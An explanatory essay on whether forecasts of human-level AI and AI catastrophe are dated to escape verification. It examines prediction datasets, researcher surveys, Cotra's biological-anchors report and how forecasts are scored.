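# Do AI risk forecasters choose horizons that escape verification?

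## What makes a forecast checkable

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence often attach dates and probabilities to human-level AI, meaning AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people do, and to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. These forecasts come from individual researchers, company heads, surveys, prediction markets and tournaments, and people cite them in arguments about what governments should do. A forecast's horizon is the time between making it and the date by which someone can check it. Critics complain that AI forecasters choose horizons long enough that nobody can show they were wrong.

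The strongest version of the charge is that forecasters gain influence now and are never held accountable for their mistakes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who himself warns of AI catastrophe, observed in *Superintelligence* that a date about twenty years off is near enough to win attention but far enough away that nobody can rule out the necessary breakthroughs (quoted in Carrigan 2023, *Two decades as the sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change*). He added that twenty years may be about what remains of a typical forecaster's career, which limits the damage to their reputation if the prediction fails. Forecasts of extinction seem even worse, because nobody would be alive to confirm a correct one. And according to the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, hardly any evidence arrives in the meantime that could change a forecaster's opinion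 in either direction.

The charge combines three claims, any of which could be true even if the other two are false. The clustering claim is that predicted dates cluster far in the future. The evasion claim is that forecasters pick those dates because they are far away. The untestability claim is that nothing we could observe before then would count for or against the forecast.

A count can settle the clustering claim, so long as whoever does the counting collects predictions without regard to how they turned out. One count of 95 predictions, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises, did find many dates 15 to 25 years ahead. But a count says almost nothing about motive. For the evasion claim the useful evidence is whether the forecaster picked the date, and what the forecaster did as it drew near. The untestability claim calls for a search for cruxes, nearer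 questions whose answers would change someone's belief about the distant one. If forecasters named such questions in advance and then moved when the answers came in, the claim is false for them. (The usual measure of a crux is its value of information, the amount by which learning the answer should reduce uncertainty about the distant question.)

### Resolution and scoring

A forecasting question resolves when stated criteria settle its answer. "AI will transform society by 2045" has a horizon but may never resolve, because people can argue indefinitely over what counts as transformation.

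Forecasters can have good reasons for this kind of vagueness. In *Broad timelines*, Ord (2026) gives dates for AI that could take over the world if its goals went wrong and that is already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. A commenter objected that people would disagree for years about whether AI had met this definition. Ord agreed that it was vague but kept it. To answer a more precise question, such as when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, forecasters must work out how hard the final 1% would be, and humans may keep some of those jobs only for reasons of legal responsibility. Those details have little to do with the deadline Ord cares about, which is when humanity needs to have solved the safety problem. Relevance and checkability can also conflict in the choice of dates. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a paper on forecasting tournaments,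 warns that the questions most relevant to policy may take decades to resolve rigorously.

Once questions resolve, anyone can score the forecaster. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about 80% of the events given an 80% chance happen. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, so lower is better. If a forecaster gives 80% to each of five events and four of them happen, each of the four scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, the fifth scores (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64, and the average is 0.16. Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25.

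Five questions are far too few to tell skill from luck, and a list of successes can't do it either. In TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, the futurist Ray Kurzweil reports that 86% of 147 predictions he made in 1999 about 2009 were correct to within a year. Without a probability for each prediction, we can't tell whether that hit rate was better or worse than he should have expected.

### Who chose the date

A forecast's horizon can show evasion only if the forecaster chose it, for example by announcing a date. Forecasters who answer somebody else's question have an assigned horizon. If a tournament organiser asks how likely extinction is by 2100, the distant date reflects the organiser's interests, and forecasters who answer are not evading verification.

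Surveys fall somewhere between, because a respondent who names the year by which human-level AI is 50% likely chooses that year, but the wording of the question influences the choice. AI Impacts (2015), a research project on AI timelines, notes that people's answers imply earlier dates when asked for the year that matches a given probability than when asked for the probability by a given year.

The dates forecasters choose do arrive, including distant ones. An anonymous website, the *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026), lists the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Simon chose the horizon that Bostrom describes and was still alive when it ended in 1985. In 1970, Marvin Minsky allowed only three to eight years. Because the site collects failures, it cannot show how common they are. AI Impacts describes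 a 1972 survey whose median respondent expected human-level AI in about 2022, a fifty-year horizon that has also ended.

### Whether the date stays put

An honest person with very wide uncertainty will often give a distant date, so such a date is not in itself a sign of evasion. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. Anyone who has to reduce a range like that to one number will say something like "ten or twenty years". Forecasters famous for short timelines also have wide ranges. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks 2028 is the most likely year for the arrival of AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But Ord reports that Kokotajlo's median is 2030, with an 80% interval from 2027 to beyond 2050.

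A forecaster who is evading verification and one who is honestly uncertain may word a forecast the same way. Comparing the dates each predicts over the years helps to tell them apart. Someone who said "twenty years" in 2006 meant 2026, and if the same person says it now, they mean 2046. A predicted date can also stay the same or move closer.

Kurzweil told Science Friday that in 1999 he predicted that by 2029 a computer would do anything a human can do. He has kept that date since, so the horizon has shrunk from thirty years to about three. Someone who wanted to avoid a check would be unlikely to keep the date, though keeping it is no evidence that 2029 is right.

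Fusion power is the standard example of a forecast date that keeps moving later. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tested the joke that fusion is always thirty years away by collecting 45 publications from the past four decades and fitting a curve to the waits they mention. Counting decades back from 2022, the last year of the data, the curve puts power from a first plant 19.3 years away in 1992, 28.3 in 2002, 27.8 in 2012 and 17.8 in 2022. Those waits point to about 2011, 2030, 2040 and 2040, so the expected date moved later for twenty years and then stopped moving. The evidence is rough because the search was not systematic and some of the publications only repeat the joke, which Takeda and colleagues counted as a sincere estimate. A receding date also doesn't mean that a technology will never arrive. In Physics Today's *Fusion power's future*,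 a physicist with sixty years in plasma physics recalls people telling the same joke about electric rocket propulsion, which hundreds of spacecraft now use.

Forecasts with near dates can also be pushed back. Marcus (2026) compares two of Musk's forecasts in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI smarter than any one human would arrive around the end of 2025. In August 2026, he gave the end of 2027 as the date for AI that can do anything digital at a superhuman level. The second claim is broader, so Musk did not simply postpone the first. But both horizons were within two years, so a critic who looked only for distant dates would have missed both forecasts.

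A forecast date can move later for legitimate reasons, which complicates the test. An atom with a half-life of twenty years always has even odds of lasting another twenty, however long it has already lasted, so the median date for its decay keeps moving later while it survives. Wide uncertainty has a milder version of the same effect. Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years. If those years pass without it and without any other news, the remaining 80% of the probability spreads over the later years, and the new median becomes the year by which Ord previously gave 60%, which is later than the original median of 2038. An honest forecaster's date should therefore slip a little when nothing happens, and a published distribution lets anyone work out by how much. A date that slips much further than that without explanation is suspect.

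Forecasts of human-level AI moved later, then earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reviewed 19 surveys and found that dates had moved later since 2016, with most group estimates falling between 2040 and 2070. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND that was largely drafted by language models and checked by staff, describes a shift over five years from mid-century towards the near term in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. Forecasters who wanted to avoid being checked would not have brought their dates closer. But these are groups whose members change from year to year, so the average can move without anyone changing their mind. The test works best on one named person who makes the same prediction repeatedly.

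### Why a near date is not enough

By late 2026, many warnings have short horizons. Wennerberg (2026) quotes two in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic sees a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris sees maybe a 20% chance that AI will disrupt normal life within a year, through death, enslavement or something like a major war. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told a television interviewer that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026) rejects that warning in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*.

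None of these dates is far off. Yet the passing of the date would barely test them, and the arithmetic is short. Suppose one person gives extinction within a decade 10% and another gives it 0.1%, and that an onlooker starts out thinking each equally likely to be right. The decade passes and everyone is alive. The first person had given that outcome 90%, the second 99.9%. Survival therefore favours the second by

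0.999 / 0.90 ≈ 1.11 to 1,

and the onlooker's even odds move to about 53 to 47. If both repeated their forecasts every ten years, it would take roughly 22 uneventful decades for the odds to reach ten to one.

How checkable a forecast is depends more on its confidence than on how near its date is. If the first person had said 90%, a single quiet decade would have moved the odds to about 91 to 9. Coxon gives a date but only a "might" instead of a probability, so survival to 2031 would not contradict the forecast. Shlegeris's forecast is easier to check than Hubinger's because it includes wars and other damage that would leave people alive to notice.

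*Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* makes a similar calculation about the war in Ukraine. One theory gives each new Western weapon delivery a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear strike, and the other gives it no chance. Someone who starts out thinking the theories equally likely should, after three deliveries without a strike, still give the first a 48.5% chance of being right and the second 51.5%. The essay compares such warnings to those of a doctor who cautions against taking 100 mg of an untested drug, then 250, then 500, and is "wrong" each time until the patient takes 1000 mg and dies. The essay limits this defence to dangers that grow with the dose or the technology, and to people who gave low probabilities. Someone who says 98% and is wrong should lose credibility quickly.

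Critics like to compare AI forecasts to Paul Ehrlich's population forecasts, as Recht (2026) does in *The Doom Franchise*. Ehrlich predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s. His case is a good reason to distrust confident prophecy, but it is not an example of a horizon that escapes checking, because he gave a near date with no hedge and was proved wrong by the end of the decade.

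Extinction forecasts are also peculiar in that a correct one can never earn credit, because they can be scored only if humanity survives. In that case, a forecaster who said 10% gets a Brier score of 0.01 on that question and one who said 0.1% gets 0.000001, so the lower probability always gets the better score. AI Impacts points out that prediction markets have the same defect, since they cannot reward a forecast if the predicted event prevents the payout.

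The penalty for overestimating a small risk is real but tiny. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compares a forecaster who always gives the true probability with one who also knows it but never goes below 1%. It would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the first get a better Brier score. The essay also argues that scoring encourages forecasters to guess too high, because the logarithmic score, an alternative to the Brier score, imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens. That is a fair worry for rare disasters with survivors, but it gets the direction wrong for extinction, since nobody would be left to impose the penalty.

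### Borrowing a record from other questions

Sarma and colleagues doubt that a forecaster's record on resolved questions is a good substitute when a long-range forecast cannot itself be checked. A person may be well calibrated on whether an AI system will pass 90% on a named multiple-choice test by a named year, yet badly calibrated on when AI will reach human level. The second question has a longer horizon and is less precise, so skill at the first may not carry over. The RAND review offers this as a caution and cites no data for it.

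*Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda that shares its main title with the 2022 survey paper, found little work on how well long-range forecasting performs. It contrasts a suggested limit of roughly five years for geopolitical forecasts with Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips, which held for nearly fifty. That success is less clear-cut than it looks because, as Sarma and colleagues note, chipmakers adopted Moore's law as a shared target and worked to meet it. The agenda recommended revisiting an existing study of technology forecasts, which covers computing but doesn't separate out AI, to check how the AI predictions in it had fared.

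## Ninety-five dated predictions of human-level AI

The main support for the clustering claim is the count of 95 predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They set out to test two pieces of folklore. The first is that forecasters always say human-level AI is 15 to 25 years away, for much the same reasons that Bostrom gives for the appeal of a twenty-year date. The second is that they expect it to arrive just before they die.

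Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), searched the literature from 1950 onwards and collected 257 predictions. They counted almost any claim about AI's future, including the argument that computers can't think because they don't have bodies. Of the 257, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, which here means a machine with cognitive abilities comparable to a human's. People who thought AI impossible gave no date, so they aren't among the 95.

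### From a sentence to a year

Very few of the 95 forecasters named a year and a probability. Armstrong read the statements and reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, so "2030 to 2050" became 2040. If a forecaster gave a year with 50% probability, Armstrong used that year. He counted a survey of experts as one prediction and used the median expert's date. If someone gave a date only for partial AI or superintelligent AI, Armstrong used that date without adjusting it.

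Phrases like "within thirty years" were harder to date, because they can mean a range with a midpoint fifteen years away or a deadline thirty years away. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later edit of the same collection, gives the example of two people expecting AI "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years". They probably mean much the same thing, but the midpoint rule could put them fifty years apart. The rule can also create a peak 16 to 25 years ahead, where predictions cluster according to the folklore, because anything from "within 32 years" to "within 50 years" has a midpoint in that range. Armstrong judged these phrases one at a time, so it isn't clear how much of the peak comes from the rule.

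The predictions cluster 16 to 25 years ahead, with 34 of the 95 (36%) in that range. Twelve were more than 75 years ahead, according to Armstrong's blog post *AI timeline predictions* (2012). Without those twelve, the share in the 16-to-25-year range is about 40%, whereas an even spread over 75 years would put only about 13% in any ten-year range.

But Armstrong chose the band after looking at the predictions. He started from the stereotype that any new technology is 20 to 30 years away, found that the dates didn't quite fit it, and observed that a 15-to-25-year version would. A band chosen this way will usually contain more of the predictions than one chosen beforehand.

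Most of these dates can be checked. The median date is 2030, so about half of the predictions will have come due by the end of that year. Predictions made in 2000 that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away have already come due.

### Older and newer predictions

Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012, most of them from before the "AI winter" of the eighties and nineties, when interest in AI collapsed. Armstrong and Sotala charted the horizons of these failed predictions, and the result resembled their chart for all the predictions. Armstrong thought it very unlikely that well-informed modern forecasters would produce the same spread of horizons as their mistaken predecessors by coincidence, and concluded that the same biases were probably at work.

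The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because fifteen is a small number and a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its horizon was short enough, which for a forecast made in 1990 meant 22 years or less. Armstrong's post does report one difference: nobody in the collection looked more than fifty years ahead until the 1990s. Early sceptics tended to call AI impossible, while later ones were more likely to say it would take a century or two. That shift added distant dates to the collection without changing how soon the optimists expected AI.

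AI Impacts made a better comparison after cleaning the data. It removed duplicates, surveys, entries from biased searches and predictions that weren't about general AI, then added some that Wang and Potter had missed, for a total of 65 predictions. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the number of years it looked ahead was only 0.13. Forecasters before and after 2000 gave similar waits. The share expecting AI within any given number of years never differed between the two groups by more than about 15 percentage points. The exception was six predictions from before 1980, which all gave waits shorter than the overall median of thirty years. That would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time.

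If the typical wait stays the same as the years pass, the typical predicted date moves later. In this sense the collection resembles the fusion forecasts. However, most of the 65 predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so they provide little evidence of how forecasts moved over longer periods. Different people also made the early and late predictions.

### Just in time to live forever

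The Maes-Garreau law is the claim that people predict exciting technologies will arrive just within their own lifetimes. Kevin Kelly, an editor of the magazine *Wired*, proposed the law in 2007, naming it after Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, and the writer Joel Garreau. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces the evidence to an anecdote from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. He told Kelly that Maes had looked up everyone she could find who had publicly predicted the transfer of human minds into computers, and had plotted their predicted dates against the years in which they would turn seventy. The two matched for each person. According to Kelly, nobody kept the data. His own small search for predictions of a technological singularity showed only that many people expected one within their lifetimes.

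Sotala tested the law on forecasts of human-level AI by comparing each predicted date with the year the forecaster could expect to die. In a first pass, 6 of 37 predictions (16%) fell within five years of the expected death. In the published paper, 12 of 55 (22%) did. Most of the rest were far from the expected death, often by decades.

AI Impacts used a different method and found almost no correlation (-0.017) between a forecaster's age and the number of years until the predicted date. If the law were true, the correlation would be strongly negative, because a seventy-year-old would have to expect AI much sooner than a thirty-year-old to live to see it.

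The law may still hold for the forecasts of mind uploading that Maes collected. AI Impacts points out that uploading might save forecasters from death, whereas human-level AI might not, so they have less reason for wishful thinking about when human-level AI will arrive.

The same correlation counts against one version of the evasion claim, that forecasters choose dates safely after their own retirement. If they did, a sixty-year-old could say "ten years" while a thirty-year-old would need to say "thirty-five", and this too would produce a strong negative correlation between age and horizon. The data give no sign that forecasters fit the date to their own careers, but they don't rule out a looser kind of evasion, in which people of all ages settle on twenty years because it sounds safe.

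### An error in the spreadsheet

The paper's most quotable finding was that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that this was a mistake, and both Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

Katja Grace, who worked on the edited collection at AI Impacts, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It did have eight columns for how the forecaster reached the prediction, such as by a causal model or a philosophical argument. One of these, "expert authority", applied to 62 predictions, the same as the number of "experts" in the paper. Sotala suggested that he and his co-author must have misread that column.

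"Expert authority" seems to have meant that an expert gave a date without further reasons, or that a non-expert relied on what experts thought. An AI researcher who built a model would therefore count as a non-expert in the paper, as Marcus Hutter did, while the writer Brad Darrach counted as an expert. Several people, including Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, were in both groups because they had made more than one prediction, which would tend to make the groups agree. These repeats made up only a little over 10% of the data, however, and Grace thought the nearly arbitrary mixture of people in each group was a larger problem.

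Armstrong then redid the analysis with AI Impacts' categories, which separate researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI) from other AI researchers.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Predictions seem to depend on who makes them. People who choose to work on AGI presumably think it is feasible, and they expect it sooner than other AI researchers do. Among predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts found that the median for AGI researchers was 18 years earlier than the median for other AI researchers. The groups are small, though, with 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers and six people in each of the remaining groups.

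Armstrong still saw a tendency to predict 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except "others". But this range was about fifteen years wide, up from ten, and still held only 36% of the predictions, the same share as before. Part of the difference comes from how AI Impacts dated the statements. It recorded the earliest year by which a statement implied that AI was more likely than not, rather than a midpoint, and this moved the median from 2030 to 2037.

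Most of the paper's other results did not depend on the faulty column. The predicted dates still cluster, though less sharply, the forecasters still disagree by decades, and age still has no visible effect. But the correction removes the suggestion that experts and amateurs pick their dates out of the same psychological habit, which was the closest the paper came to evidence about motive.

### Platt's law

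Another version of the folklore, Platt's law, has a longer horizon: strong AI, roughly another name for human-level AI, is always thirty years away when someone makes a forecast. People usually trace the law to Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), which predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Vinge added that, as the writer Charles Platt had pointed out, AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. The thirty years in that remark is how long people had been making the claims, which may differ from how far ahead each claim looked.

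Vinge saw that readers could count "thirty years" from any date, so he also gave calendar years. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is four years from now.

The median wait in AI Impacts' collection is thirty years, which matches Platt's law, but individual forecasts vary, so the word "always" in the law is wrong. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, predicted in 1988 that strong AI would arrive in 2010, 22 years later. In 1999, the teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent voice on the dangers of AI, called 2020, about twenty years away, the most realistic estimate for an AI that improves itself beyond human level. He has since cited the forecast as one of his mistakes.

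It was Yudkowsky who made Platt's law into a serious accusation, against a much more elaborate forecast than any of these.

### How the biological anchors led to 2050

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra wrote a long report for Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, forecasting when transformative AI would arrive. Transformative AI means AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. *Biological Anchors*, a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives Cotra's forecast as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. People usually round the median to 2050.

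Cotra's method compares the computation needed to train such an AI with the computation developers will be able to afford. Nobody knew the first quantity, so Cotra used several guesses from biology, the "anchors" in the report's usual name. For some, Cotra started from the computing power of the human brain and estimated how much computation it would take to train a neural network of similar size. The answer depended on whether the AI had to learn tasks lasting seconds, weeks or years. Another anchor, at the high end, was the total computation that animal brains had performed over evolution. Cotra weighted these guesses by plausibility and combined them.

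Cotra estimated the other quantity, "effective compute", by projecting how fast companies would raise their spending, how fast chips would get cheaper, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation needed for a given result. Multiplying these gives the growth in effective compute. The forecast date is when effective compute reaches the requirement.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary conversation with Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky asks whether its report puts AGI about thirty years away. Told that the median is 2050, he cites Platt's law. When the fictional Open Philanthropy mentions its estimate that algorithmic progress halves the necessary computation every two to three years, Yudkowsky says he had been wondering what "tunable underdetermined parameters" had allowed the model to arrive at thirty years. He is suggesting that the answer came first and the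 assumptions were fitted to it, perhaps without anyone noticing.

Yudkowsky also rejected the anchors themselves. He argued that brains run on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He argued that they use computation differently too. Since researchers keep looking for methods that need less computation, he expected them to reach AGI by a route the report did not cover.

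In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy makes a claim that bears directly on the receding-date test: the same method, applied in earlier years, would also have pointed to around 2050. If so, the wait was thirty years only because of when Cotra did the work, and a report from 2010 would have said forty. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could have applied the method in the past without hindsight, because there are always many trends to choose from and we only learn later which ones mattered.

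A forecast's resemblance to earlier ones is also a weak objection to it unless the earlier ones were bad. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, people who said "thirty years" in 2000 will have been right. Even Moravec would have been off by only twenty years over a 42-year wait, an excusable error for a technology that nobody knew how to build.

### The parameter that was wrong

Five years of data were enough to show where Cotra's forecast went wrong. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) looks back at the report, drawing on John Crox's 2025 review of a later version of the model. The projections for spending and chip prices were close, but the model put algorithmic progress at about 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. Overall, it projected that effective compute would grow 3.6 times a year, and it actually grew 10.7 times.

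To see how much that matters, suppose that transformative AI needs a trillion times as much effective compute as the largest AI of 2020. Each year of growth at 3.6 times covers log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 0.56 of the twelve factors of ten, and each year at 10.7 times covers 1.03. The wait is therefore

12 / 0.56 ≈ 21 years or 12 / 1.03 ≈ 12 years.

This is much simpler than the real model, which behaves similarly. Tom Davidson's 2023 update, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development, moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox then put in the newer growth figures, the median moved to 2030.

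Yudkowsky had identified the right parameter. Cotra's estimate of it rested mainly on one paper, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate because researchers can improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a broad goal. This judgement call pushed the forecast date later.

But Cotra's handling of it does not look like evasion. She wrote in the report that she had spent the least time on this part of the model and that many readers would want to change her assumptions, and the report came with tools for doing so. Alexander mainly criticizes the model as overconfident, since it gave less than a 10% chance of AI arriving as early as people now expect. He also notes that the paradigm shift Yudkowsky expected hasn't come, and that progress has followed measurable trends much as Cotra assumed.

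The episode also counts against the claim that these forecasts are untestable. The report's horizon was about thirty years, but anyone could check its assumptions about spending, chips and algorithms every year, and its median became hard to defend long before 2050. No one can yet check, however, whether enough effective compute will produce transformative AI, as the report forecast.

### Where Cotra's date went

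By 2022, Cotra had brought her median forward to about 2040, cutting the wait from thirty years to eighteen. Under Platt's law, it should have moved to 2052 by then and to 2056 by 2026. She changed it partly because she had lowered her bar, having come to think that AI able to automate most AI research would be transformative enough, even if it couldn't yet do the work of other scientists.

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed a different milestone, a population of AIs that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she said this was more likely than not within ten years. The 2020 report was about a different event, so the dates aren't directly comparable. The new milestone is no easier to reach, though, because the AIs would have to run their own power plants and chip factories. In *hurtling through 2026* (2026),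 she reported that by August she thought milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted in January.

Cotra moved her date closer because a great deal happened. She is only one forecaster, chosen here because Yudkowsky's accusation made her famous for saying "thirty years", but her case is also the best-documented test of whether someone who said that would keep saying it.

### Reading motive from a peak

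For most forecasters in the collection, we can't test whether they pushed their dates back. That would require repeated predictions from the same person, and AI Impacts removed those made less than ten years apart. Removing them was sensible for counting opinions, since people who made frequent predictions would otherwise have been counted several times.

The peak also has innocent explanations. Armstrong and Sotala describe a group of forecasts that extrapolate computing power until it matches the brain. People who use the same trend will tend to name the same calendar years, whatever their motives. Their predicted waits would shrink as those years approached, whereas forecasters who wanted to avoid being proved wrong would keep the wait constant and move the year. A commenter on Armstrong's post redrew the chart to check for this and thought the predictions clustered around particular dates,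 such as 2000 and then the 2020s and 2030s. Another commenter warned that there were too few points for such clusters to mean much. Because most of the predictions come from a single twenty-year period, it is hard to tell whether forecasters favoured particular years or a particular wait.

Published dates also depend on who chooses to publish. People who expect AI soon have more reason to publish a date, and AI Impacts found that surveys of similar groups gave dates roughly a decade later than published predictions did. Very distant dates often come from sceptics, who are playing down the technology. In the Asterisk conversation, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gave a median of fifty years for self-sufficient AI and less than a 10% chance within twenty. Nobody will check that median for a long time, but Lee is not raising an alarm that a distant date would protect from being checked.

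Alexander lists two opposite charges among the bad criticisms of Cotra's report. One is that forecasters predict AGI late enough that nobody can check, and the other is that they predict it early because they want to live forever. The ninety-five predictions are fairly good evidence against the second charge, because a wish to survive should make the predicted dates vary with the forecasters' ages. A wish to avoid embarrassment could produce a peak in predictions twenty years ahead, but so could a shared trend line, a vague sense that AI is neither close nor remote, or Armstrong's way of turning "within forty years" into a date.

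## Surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2023

Forecasters have much less reputation at stake when they give a date for human-level AI in an anonymous survey than when they publish one. If the fear of being checked makes forecasters choose later dates, anonymous dates should be earlier than public ones. Katja Grace's surveys make it possible to test this, because thousands of AI researchers have answered almost the same questions since 2016.

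### Who answered, and what Grace asked

Grace's team surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. In 2016, 352 replied, a response rate of about 21%. The 2022 survey received 738 replies (17%). For 2023, the team expanded from two publication venues to six, contacted about 20,000 people and received 2,778 replies (15%). The team promised to keep responses anonymous in the questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and made a similar promise in the 2023 invitations.

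Those invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to take part. They offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work. But anonymous respondents have less reason to think hard, because wrong forecasts can't be traced to them. Only 7.6% said they had given a great deal of thought to when human-level AI would arrive.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2022 and 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in October 2025. To measure expectations about human-level AI, they asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and separately when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions concern what is feasible, so an occupation counts as automatable even if employers go on hiring people.

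The question format also varied. Half the respondents named the number of years until they would give the milestone a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, so they chose their own horizons. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within assigned horizons of 10, 20 and 50 years (40 for the question about tasks). The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves to get a group forecast.

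| Group forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10% chance by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50% chance by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 10% chance by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation, 50% chance by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

If researchers had always forecast the same wait, the 2061 date in the second row would have moved to 2067 in 2022 and 2068 in 2023. Instead the wait shrank from 45 years to 38 and then to 24. Most of that drop came in the fourteen months between the last two surveys, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Surveying more venues in 2023 doesn't explain the drop, because respondents from the original two conferences gave nearly the same dates as the rest.

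The forecast date for automating every occupation moved 26 years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 48 years earlier in 2023. The 2016 and 2022 dates are based on only 97 and 202 answers, so some of the movement may be noise.

Grace and colleagues also estimated the date indirectly, by asking respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. Extending those rates gave a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 that respondents gave for every task when asked directly. The comparison shows no obvious sign that respondents added extra years to their direct forecasts. It is a rough check, since AI could match humans in most research areas and still fail at many tasks.

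Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024. In July 2025 she told a forum user, AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, that the results should be out soon. In June 2026, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods still listed them as coming soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives newer expert dates, from a different panel. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In Grace's 2023 survey, 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 39% said faster. The questions in these two surveys differ too much to measure a trend.

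### Seventy years between two wordings

A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job, because jobs are made of tasks. The milestone for jobs should therefore arrive no later than the milestone for tasks. Yet the 2023 forecast puts it 69 years later, and the gap was more than sixty years in each of the earlier surveys. Respondents also expected AI to replace surgeons and AI researchers after the date by which they expected it to do every task.

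Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they point out two differences between the sets of questions. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. And before giving a date for all occupations, people had to estimate when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher would be automated, then think of a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate probably makes full automation seem further off.

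*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the raw answers, which show the gap before any curve-fitting. Among people who named their own years, the median time to a 50% chance was 20 years for tasks and 70 years for occupations. People who were asked for the chance within 20 years gave medians of 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

Forecasts also depended a good deal on whether researchers named a year or a probability. The 50% point for AI that can do every task was 17 years away among those who named years for given probabilities, and 34 years away among those who named probabilities for given years. This fits poorly with the claim that forecasters choose horizons that escape verification, since researchers who could pick any horizon picked nearer ones than the answers about fixed years implied.

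Alexander's 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly* suggests that people with no settled view make one up on the spot, so small changes in wording have large effects. Many of the respondents work in areas such as computer vision or robot arms and may never have considered when machines will do everything. If this is right, respondents neither hold 2116 as a settled view nor chose it to escape verification, and the date carries very little information.

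Adamczewski's remedy is to pool the two questions, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He also checked which date other writers repeat, using the first twenty works that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey. Seven gave at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. The sample is small, but people who wanted a forecast that nobody could check would have had more reason to cite the date for occupations, 2116.

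### Anonymous dates and public ones

AI Impacts compared several surveys with public predictions by similar groups of people, drawn from the collection behind the ninety-five predictions. The survey medians were up to two decades later than the public predictions, and roughly one decade later overall. If forecasters chose later dates in public to avoid being proved wrong, the public predictions should have been later than the survey medians.

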